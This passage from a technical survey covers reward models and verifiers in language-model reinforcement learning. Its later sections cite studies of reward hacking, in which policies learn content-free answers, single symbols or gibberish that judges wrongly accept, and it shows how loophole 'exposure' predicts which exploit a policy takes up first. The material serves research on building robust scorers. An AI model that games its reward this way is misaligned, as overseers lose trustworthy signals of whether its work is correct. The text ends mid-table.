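Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The largest possible gain is roughly

gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a particular prompt.

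The law has two limits because a policy needs both room to change and information about what to change to. A budget of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ answers. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contains no information about the rest. Once the policy can pick the best of those 2pM answers, a larger K brings no further gain and leaves more room for over-optimisation.

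Suppose M is 100,000 and p is 1%. The comparisons then cover at most about 2,000 suitable answers. Since log 2,000 is 7.6, there is little point in allowing a KL divergence much above 7.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this figure to 9.9 but would increase the maximum gain by only 14%.

In this model, p represents how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. A narrow scorer on an unfamiliar task can be thought of as having a low p, and reducing p to a tenth has the same effect as discarding 90% of the data. This probably understates the problem with narrow scorers, because the law assumes the best possible use of the data, in which answers without any evidence count as average, whereas a real scorer may confidently give them high ratings.

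Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each scorer could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels contained noise, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

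Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of broader data. It also used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates reinforcement learning, without training any policy.

### Two verifiers that rerank equally well

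Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that two similar rerankers behaved very differently as rewards. Both are verifiers that read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem, including the final change to the code. Without running any tests, each verifier outputs a probability that the fix works.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, reranking with verifier A raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points, and with verifier B by 4.5. When the verifiers served as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, but training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

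Part of the explanation is discrimination, which Shum and colleagues measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. Reranking can hide such a difference. Suppose a group contains two correct fixes, scored 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong ones, scored 0.7 and 0.6. A reranker picks the fix scored 0.9 and gets the problem right. But only two of the four pairings of a correct fix with a wrong one are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

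GRPO would turn these scores into advantages of +1.18 and −1.57 for the correct fixes and +0.39 and 0 for the wrong ones. The update would strongly discourage one correct fix and reinforce one wrong fix.

The verifiers also differed in calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. If attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the error for that score range is 0.3. The expected calibration error averages these errors over ten score ranges, weighted by the number of attempts in each. A's expected calibration error was a third of B's.

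It is less clear how much calibration contributed to the collapse. Shum and colleagues argue that miscalibrated scores bias the update, but they derive this for a simple method that uses raw scores as rewards. Their experiments used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares attempts within a group, so only calibration errors that vary within a group would distort the update. AUC is also an inexact measure of reward quality here, because they calculated it over pooled attempts at all 500 problems. A verifier can get a good AUC partly by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it rank attempts at the same problem.

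Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's data was broader. It came from several collections of software problems and several coding models, with two successful attempts for every failure. B's data came from one collection, SWE-rebench, and excluded attempts by the model under test, with four failures for every success. Because the ratio of successes to failures also differed, the difference between the verifiers may not be due to breadth alone. In a separate comparison, moving from B's ratio to A's reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.080 on attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash.

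Shum and colleagues also compared data sources directly. These are the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, with reranking over 32 attempts.

| Training data | AUC | Calibration error | Problems solved after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.076 | 61.2% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.033 | 58.4% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.087 | 58.8% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.034 | 60.2% |
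| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.087 | 61.0% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.138 | 59.6% |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.067 | 61.2% |

SWE-rebench alone had the best AUC, and adding SWE-Gym and SWE-smith lowered it slightly. But those two combined had a much better AUC than either alone. It seems that mixing sources can make up for weaker data without improving on the best source.

Training on attempts from different models helped more consistently. Using attempts by both the model under test and another model gave an AUC of 0.804, against 0.785 and 0.778 for either alone. The pattern was the same for a larger coding model. This fits the earlier evidence that scorers learn patterns specific to the models in their training data. Shum and colleagues didn't report a reinforcement learning run for each mixture, so these results don't show which verifiers make better rewards.

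The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts. A policy trained with both its score and software test results as the reward solved 54.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained with tests alone. Another policy was trained with a poorly calibrated verifier that reranked about as well as SWE-RM but had a lower AUC. That policy solved 15.0% of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, while a policy trained with SWE-RM's score alone solved 31.3%. The poorly calibrated verifier was trained on only 5,000 attempts, so it may have had other weaknesses.

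### Tied scores

A scorer can also fail as a reward by giving too many answers the same score. A tie hardly matters in reranking if the tied answers are equally good, but if they differ in quality, the policy can't learn that difference from their scores. When every answer in a group gets the same score, the group provides no signal, as in most of the groups in *Re3Rank*.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tied scores when off-the-shelf language models judge medical and scientific answers. The judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written for the question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In one example, a group of eight answers has six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. GRPO gives the six tied answers the same advantage, +0.47, even if one of them is much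 better than the other five.

The researchers compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges.

Yet in all four settings, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less with the verdicts of three larger models than its true-or-false answers did. These levels of agreement are hard to compare, because a rating can be partly right while a true-or-false answer can't. Still, the judge that looked less accurate mostly gave a more useful reward. Many of the differences between policies were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the final policies, belongs to the same family as the stronger judge.

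Asking the judge to check all the criteria at once takes less compute but usually produced more ties. In the worst case, with the smaller judge, 63.6% of pairs and 33.8% of whole groups were tied, up from 26.3% and 2.6%. The resulting policy did worse on both science tests.

More ties didn't always mean a worse policy, however. In one medical setting, having GPT-OSS-20B give its verdict without an explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of tied groups from 6.2% to 38.8%. Tied groups provided no signal, but the policy's final scores were almost unchanged, so the remaining groups were evidently enough.

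### Tests that predict over-optimisation

Accuracy alone is a weak guide for identifying a poor reward before training a policy with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could differ widely in over-optimisation. For a fixed labelling budget, the paper recommends testing on more answers per prompt instead of more prompts.

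Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a static test that would work better. They used 14 existing reward models and mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold standard. For each reward model, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to both the proxy and the gold scores and calculated

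γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

A γ of 0 means the proxy and gold scores rise together perfectly. Reward models with a lower γ tended to produce better results in both best-of-n and PPO. But measuring γ for a single reward model takes more than 500,000 generated answers, so Kim and colleagues compared how well 16 test designs that need fewer answers predicted γ. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that five of these designs explained, across two policies and two gold standards.

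| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without alignment training | 1–3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 60–82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic variants of one GPT-4o answer | 7–21% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 74–92% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 84–94% |

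RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the pairing in the first row for mathematics. This pairing predicts almost nothing, probably because the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model can do well on such a test by recognising the style of the answer, without checking the mathematics.

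The best design uses varied correct answers and varied wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores a correct answer above all the wrong ones. Comparing the same answers in pairs and averaging the results explained less of the variation, 71–89%. The stricter rule is closer to selection, where a single overrated wrong answer can be chosen.

Even so, the test that best predicts γ isn't necessarily the best for choosing a reward. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ. It explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing benchmarks solely to match γ. Their tests cover only mathematics. Like other static tests, they use answers from models that had not been trained against the reward models being tested.

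## How a policy finds and exploits a scorer's errors

A scorer's error affects training only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it, so predicting which errors a policy will exploit requires information about both the policy and the scorer.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine that information in an error's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in one training step:

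exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the policy's outputs that follow a pattern, and the false-positive rate here is the share of those outputs that the scorer accepts. Suppose a step has 256 outputs and 2% of them, about five, follow the pattern. If a judge accepts the pattern 63% of the time, the exposure is 3.2 rewarded exploits a step on average, compared with 0.7 for a judge that accepts it 13% of the time. A pattern that makes up only 0.4% of the outputs has an exposure of 0.9 even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

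Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, and their judges checked its mathematics answers against reference answers. They studied 14 kinds of content-free answer, which have no working and no result. They measured the false-positive rates by giving each judge one example of each kind on 471 problems. They measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each set of training problems.

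Only 19 of 174,760 samples from the original policy were content-free answers of any of the 14 kinds, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore made these answers more common before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by content-free ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that each kind appeared at each percentage once.

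### From a stray sample to a takeover

The process is easy to follow in a smaller experiment with only two planted patterns, A and B. In one run, the fine-tuned policy wrote A in 2.2% of its outputs and B in 0.4%. The judge accepted A 61% of the time and B 90%, which gave A an exposure of 3.4 and B 0.9.

At the start, five or six of the 256 outputs in each step followed pattern A, an answer without content, and the judge rewarded about three of them. Every reward made A a little more likely, probably on other problems too, since such an answer fits any question. Lyu and colleagues define the start of exploitation as a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test outputs that follow A, are wrong and still pass the judge. That rise had occurred by step 50. They had predicted step 81, with a 90% window from 43 to 151.

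Pattern B then overtook A. As A filled the GRPO groups, their average reward moved towards A's acceptance rate of 61%, so writing A no longer earned more than the average, but writing B still did. B met the same threshold at step 70 and had replaced A by step 300. In a second run with the same two patterns, B disappeared from the policy's outputs before it could gain this advantage, and A kept its lead. Exposure at the start predicts which error a policy exploits first, but which error it exploits later depends on which patterns remain in its outputs.

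### Which error comes first

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had the highest exposure without being highest on either factor.

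Lyu and colleagues also compared how well different measures separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with their four main judges. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937, and propensity 0.847. Low static accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than chance. Each judge has only one accuracy score, so accuracy can't distinguish patterns within a run, but it didn't identify the vulnerable judges either.

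Higher exposure also brought exploitation forward. Across the 12 runs, the first pattern took hold at roughly

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

With natural logarithms, an exposure of 3.2 gives step 84 and an exposure of 0.7 gives a step well past 400. The runs ended at step 300, so a pattern with low exposure could have looked harmless only because training stopped. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

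Blocking a known exploit helped very little. In two extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had taken over in the original runs. Another pattern took over instead, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than it originally had. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern took over as in the original runs.

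Planting the patterns shows that a policy's propensity to write them helps cause exploitation. All three runs that started from a seeded policy led to exploitation, and none of the three matching unseeded runs did. But because the patterns were planted, the experiment can't show how often a policy would come to write them unaided. It also covered only one small policy and a fixed list of known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

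A policy may find a scorer's subtler errors more easily than it finds content-free answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges with known biases towards particular features. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin later when the favoured feature rarely appeared in successful answers. A feature that often accompanies good work becomes more common as the policy improves, even before the policy gains anything from the bias, whereas improvement does not make content-free answers more common.

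### Why hard prompts matter

In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 and the 8 appear because Lyu and colleagues' software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. If the exploit is the only accepted answer, q is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, q is 6/8 and the exploit's advantage falls to 0.54. Each honest answer also gets an advantage of 0.54, so the same update reinforces the honest answers along with the exploit.

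Lyu and colleagues tested this with two sets of problems. The policy had originally solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. They ran 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and a starting policy and differed only in the set of problems. Exploitation occurred in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. Some patterns on the easy problems didn't spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

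The judges accepted 14.7% of the content-free answers in both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems. The sets differed in the other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, which made an accepted exploit worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard set.

Rejected exploits count too. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Its average advantage is roughly

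(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

| False-positive rate of the pattern | Hard problems (q = 0.20) | Easy problems (q = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | +1.08 | −0.04 |
| 13% | −0.18 | −1.09 |

The first pattern becomes more common on hard problems but not on easy ones. The second becomes less common on both, so it might never lead to exploitation, however long the run, even though it receives 0.7 rewards per step. Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gave a better predictor than exposure, with an AUC of 0.993.

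The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but other work also links difficulty to hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking began about 70 steps later on an easier dataset than on a harder one, and doubling the length of the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a second effect of difficulty that doesn't involve training. Five models played puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes, and most used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Hard tasks may therefore make a policy more inclined to cheat as well as raise the reward for cheating.

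Difficulty also complicates comparisons between scorers. On an easy training set, a weak scorer and a strong one could both appear safe.

The order of the problems also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs were hacks. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions were left to compete with the hacks. Onset also tended to come earlier with more samples per problem.

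Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate didn't always reach onset sooner. Onset varied even between runs with identical settings. A successful hack earned full reward in their environments, so the initial hacking rate roughly measures exposure. The finding therefore suggests that exposure is better for ranking errors within one run than for ranking runs with different settings. To compare settings, they built a simulator that tracks how rewards on one problem change the policy's behaviour on others. It predicted the typical onset of new runs to within 11.3%. They also used it to help choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

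### How exploitation feeds itself

The average reward can rise even as a policy increasingly exploits a scorer's errors and gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one. At first it accepts 50% of the policy's answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%.

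Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the loss from accepted answers turning into errors, and the right side is the gain from more acceptances. Whether h grows depends on two effects. First, the errors' own contribution to the update increases with their share of the rewards, so a larger h pushes h up further. The second effect depends on what correct answers and errors have in common. Rewarding correct answers helps the exploit spread if the changes that make them more likely than rejected answers also favour errors over correct answers. If those changes favour correct answers over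 errors instead, they can outweigh the first effect and make h shrink.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's rewards, and these would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting the errors therefore requires some outside knowledge of correctness. A person can recognize that a page of content-free answers is wrong, but errors in a long proof are harder to spot. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some accepted answers made correctness rise again.

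### A mathematics verifier and the model it came from

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran the closest direct comparison between a task-specific scorer and a more general one. They first measured the errors of rule-based checkers, programs that compare a final answer with the reference. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format differed, such as 45° instead of π/4. They rejected more correct answers as the policies became stronger.

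To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid of rules and a model. The rules check each answer first, and the model checks only the answers the rules reject. This preserves the rules' reliable acceptances. However, it does not protect against content-free answers, because they always fail the rules and so always reach the model.

They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned it into a specialist, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. A larger model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 questions from the mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, and the small model judged them. Only the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's became training data, which left about 20,000 examples.

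The specialist looked better than the original model in static tests on answers the rules hadn't accepted. Its average recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, was 62%, compared with 49% for the original model. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 73%, compared with 68%. But the test answers came from the same larger model as the training answers, and both sets were genuine attempts at a solution, so neither the training nor the test gave much information about how the specialist would treat an answer with no content.

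Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepScaleR with GRPO, using GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint as the gold reward. The training reward stayed close to the gold reward with rules alone or with rules and the original model, but with the specialist the two diverged after about 450 iterations. The training reward jumped, the gold reward later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Most of the exploits were single symbols or long strings of gibberish.

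In one recorded case, the policy answered with a single symbol. The task-specific reward model's written reasoning treated the symbol as the start of an expression, completed it with the reference answer, and concluded that the two matched. In another case, the reward model copied out a random string and then judged it equivalent to the reference answer.

Nobody had planted these patterns. Each step had 8,192 outputs, 32 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, so even a very rare pattern had a good chance of appearing.

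Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science and other subjects. These runs also included General-Verifier, a scorer that another team had fine-tuned on questions from many subjects. The table shows the best score from each run, on six mathematics benchmarks for the two mathematics datasets and on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond for WebInstruct-Verified.

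| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the original model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Rules and the mathematics specialist | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

These results are from the best checkpoints, so they don't show the collapse that followed. Even at those checkpoints, the specialist was barely better than rules alone on DeepScaleR and clearly worse on the other two. On WebInstruct-Verified, its policy never beat the untrained model. The training reward there diverged from the gold standard after about 200 steps, compared with about 400 on Skywork-OR1. This would be expected if a narrow scorer is easier to exploit outside its subject. But the specialist also decided more of the rewards on WebInstruct-Verified,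 because the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers there.

Lyu and colleagues later got the same ordering with a different policy. They paired both judges with the same starting policies, so only the judges' errors could differ. On the two content-free answers they highlight, the specialist's false-positive rates were 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the specialist in all three runs and the original model in one, which was the only run where the original model had a pattern with an exposure above 1.92. The specialist again had higher static accuracy, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%.

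Huang and colleagues suggested that the original model had escaped exploitation because their policy wasn't strong enough to find its weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' policy was smaller, but it found a weakness in a single run, after writing the right pattern often enough. Luck in sampling can therefore make a vulnerable judge look safe.

A difference in prompts also weakens the comparison in both experiments. The original model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The specialist's prompt included the question but not that instruction, so some of the specialist's weakness may come from its prompt instead of its training. The original model was also not a pure generalist. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model. The experiment therefore shows what happened when a model with a mathematical background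 was specialized further.

### Probes without training

Huang and colleagues also tested many verifiers directly by giving them 13 kinds of content-free or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The comparison between general and mathematics-specialised models is cleaner within the Qwen2.5 family, because none of those models had extra training as a verifier. The table shows how often, on average, they accepted the bad answers.

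| Parameters | General model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.2% | 23.7% |
| 7 billion | 3.7% | 22.8% |
| 72 billion | 1.2% | 12.0% |

The mathematics models were much easier to fool than the general models at every size. The largest mathematics model did worse than the smallest general model, so scale didn't make up for specialisation. But these models had specialised in solving mathematics problems, not in scoring answers. The result therefore supports using general models as judges, but it is weaker evidence about scorers trained on one dataset of labels.

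A scorer that accepts few probes on average can still have serious weaknesses. The general 7-billion-parameter model accepted only 3.7% of the probes, but Lyu and colleagues found two content-free answers that it accepted on 69% and 86% of problems. When they planted both in a policy, exploitation began by step 40 in each of two runs. The 32-billion-parameter general model accepted one kind of probe 16.6% of the time, and some much larger general judges also accept content-free answers. One weakness is enough for exploitation if the policy can reach it, so the worst result in such a test is more informative than the average.

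Fine-tuning a verifier doesn't always make it easier to fool. General-Verifier accepted 7.7% of the probes, compared with 18.8% for Huang and colleagues' specialist and 12.3% for the model that specialist was fine-tuned from. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) reports that General-Verifier started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other two models also derive from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose instruction-tuned version accepted 23.7%.

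General-Verifier may have done better because its training data was broader. *General-Reasoner* (2025) says the data came from web questions in many subjects, with solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The specialist was trained on a single mathematics dataset. But the two also differed in their training methods and prompts, and General-Verifier still accepted two kinds of probe more than 20% of the time.

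### A fine-tuned verifier that held up

The most robust verifiers in Huang and colleagues' tests were fine-tuned. One of them, xVerify, is a discriminative scorer that labels each answer correct or incorrect. Its 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the probes and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4%, both less than the 72-billion-parameter general model accepted.

Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version in their hybrid and trained a policy on DeepScaleR. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard at every reported checkpoint up to step 550, about 100 steps after the specialist's reward had diverged from it. The policy finished with 21.7% accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2024, compared with a best of 20.4% with the other verifiers. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, no policy exploited the smaller version in six runs, because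 the policies had too little exposure to its errors. It accepted each of the 14 content-free answers on at most 0.4% of problems, so even a policy that wrote nothing else would have earned only about one reward a step.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a misleading answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning towards the wrong conclusion, while a discriminative verifier produces no reasoning. Second, a discriminative verifier is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant features. A generative verifier has to learn to produce whole passages of text, and may pick up superficial associations as it does.

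The recorded exploits fit the first explanation well, since the specialist's reasoning supplied the missing answer. But written reasoning alone can't explain the exploits, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also reasons at length before its verdict and accepted only 1.8% of the probes. The second explanation is harder to assess, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a generative and a discriminative verifier on the same data.

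xVerify's data differed from the specialist's in ways that could matter just as much. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained it on 43,204 examples with answers from 15 language models. The questions included multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification, in both English and Chinese. The team also rewrote final answers in more than a thousand ways so that the verifier would depend less on their format. Their guidelines told human annotators to mark a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, or if it was irrelevant but happened to contain the right one. xVerify's prompt likewise tells it to reject unclear answers.

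xVerify also differs from the specialist in being derived from general models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the 3-billion-parameter version and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the smaller one) rather than a mathematics model. Its task is narrow, since it only checks answers against a reference, but its training covered far more subjects, formats and authors than the specialist's did. Its success shows that a scorer built for one evaluation task can resist known exploits, though that resistance may come partly from the breadth of its data.

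## The case for judges trained on many tasks

xVerify had broad training data for a single evaluation task. The case for task-general judges extends that breadth to the evaluation tasks themselves. It has five premises, and each could be true or false independently of the others:

1. A judge trained on many tasks has seen more kinds of output, so fewer of a policy's answers are unfamiliar to it.
2. A shortcut that helps on one task hurts on another, so training on both discards it.
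3. Written criteria tell the judge what counts as a good answer to a particular prompt.
4. The judge keeps the knowledge and skills of the language model it started from.
5. When developers discover a flaw, they can correct it in the instructions, without collecting new labels.

The premise about shortcuts matters most for exploitation, because a policy can learn to satisfy a shortcut without writing anything better.

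### What pooling removes and what it keeps

In the earlier example, the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs on dataset A but only 20% on task B. In an equal mixture of the two, the longer answer is better in half the pairs. The score lead for the longer answer that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 1.39 on dataset A alone to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the scorer gains nothing by using length. Fullness, the real sign of quality in that example, predicts the better answer in 75% of pairs on both tasks, so the fuller answer keeps its lead of 1.10.

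Now suppose the more confident answer is better in 70% of pairs on each task. Pooling the tasks doesn't change that figure, so the scorer learns to rate confident answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A policy can gain those 0.85 points on either task by writing more confident answers. Training on more tasks removes shortcuts that differ between tasks but keeps the shared ones, which are more useful to a policy because they work on every prompt.

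Even the length shortcut disappears only if the mixture is balanced. If 90% of the pairs come from A, length is right 74% of the time and gives a lead of 1.05, larger than the lead from confidence.

The scorer must also treat the two tasks alike. A scorer that recognises the task can favour longer answers on A and shorter ones on B. It is then right 80% of the time on both, and its average loss is 0.50 instead of the 0.69 it would get by ignoring length. A judge whose instructions name the task can easily recognise it. With a hundred tasks, learning a separate rule for each takes more examples than learning one rule that works on all of them. This should favour the general rule, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

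### How developers build a broad judge

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, turned 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research into 102 tasks. All the tasks share a format of instructions, the material to evaluate and the expected verdict. They trained FLAMe on this collection, starting from Google's language model PaLM-2-24B. To keep large datasets from dominating, they capped each task's weight in the mixture at 65,536 examples. They also excluded labels written by models, which can be inaccurate.

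Later projects rely more on labels and explanations from models. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained judges from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, evaluate existing preference data and answers to knowledge tests, and kept the evaluations whose verdict matched the known label (rejection sampling). For some pairs of chat answers with contrasting styles, the larger model picked the winner itself, following stated style requirements. If one model labels many of the tasks in a mixture, a judge can learn that model's preferences as a shortcut that works across those tasks, and pooling the tasks won't remove it.

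Xu and colleagues built the FARE judges through repeated rejection sampling. In each round, the current judge writes four evaluations of every example in a new batch. The researchers randomly keep one correct evaluation per example, drop the examples that have none, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. One pass through the 2.5 million examples takes about 50 rounds for the smaller judge, which uses batches of 50,000, and about 10 for the larger one, which uses batches of 250,000. The judge learns from its own correct evaluations, so it doesn't have to imitate another model.

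The drawback is that the judge learns little from its most persistent errors, which are the ones a policy would benefit most from exploiting. If the judge gets a certain kind of example right only 1% of the time, all four evaluations will be wrong in 96% of cases, and those examples drop out of training.

Given a prompt and some answers, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for judging the answers, then a critique based on those principles, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built it by training Google's Gemma-2-27B on 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 filtered evaluations. They then trained it with GRPO, usually with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 when it didn't. The finished judge can also evaluate the same answers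 up to 32 times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

FLAMe gives the clearest evidence that judge training carries over to new tasks. Vu and colleagues tested it on 11 benchmarks outside its training tasks, and it beat the PaLM model it started from on nine, matched it on one and did slightly worse on one. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 86.0% on RewardBench, and from 54.8% to 81.1% on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a document supports a claim. But the starting model had not been trained on any of FLAMe's training data, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on many tasks from the benefit of learning to judge.

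Another of their experiments suggests that a judge needs only some of FLAMe's training tasks to do well on RewardBench. Vu and colleagues took a partly trained FLAMe, trained it briefly on one task at a time, and rated the effect on each RewardBench category as helpful, neutral or harmful. A judge trained on a mixture that gave helpful tasks more weight scored 87.0% with about 25 times fewer training examples. But it did worse elsewhere, with an accuracy of 48.7% on a test of choosing between continuations of a text, compared with 69.9% for the original FLAMe. A judge's score on one popular benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how general it is.

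FARE's gains were also uneven. This table compares the larger judge with gpt-oss-20B, the OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues started from.

| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Choosing when to use a tool | 61.3 | 76.7 |
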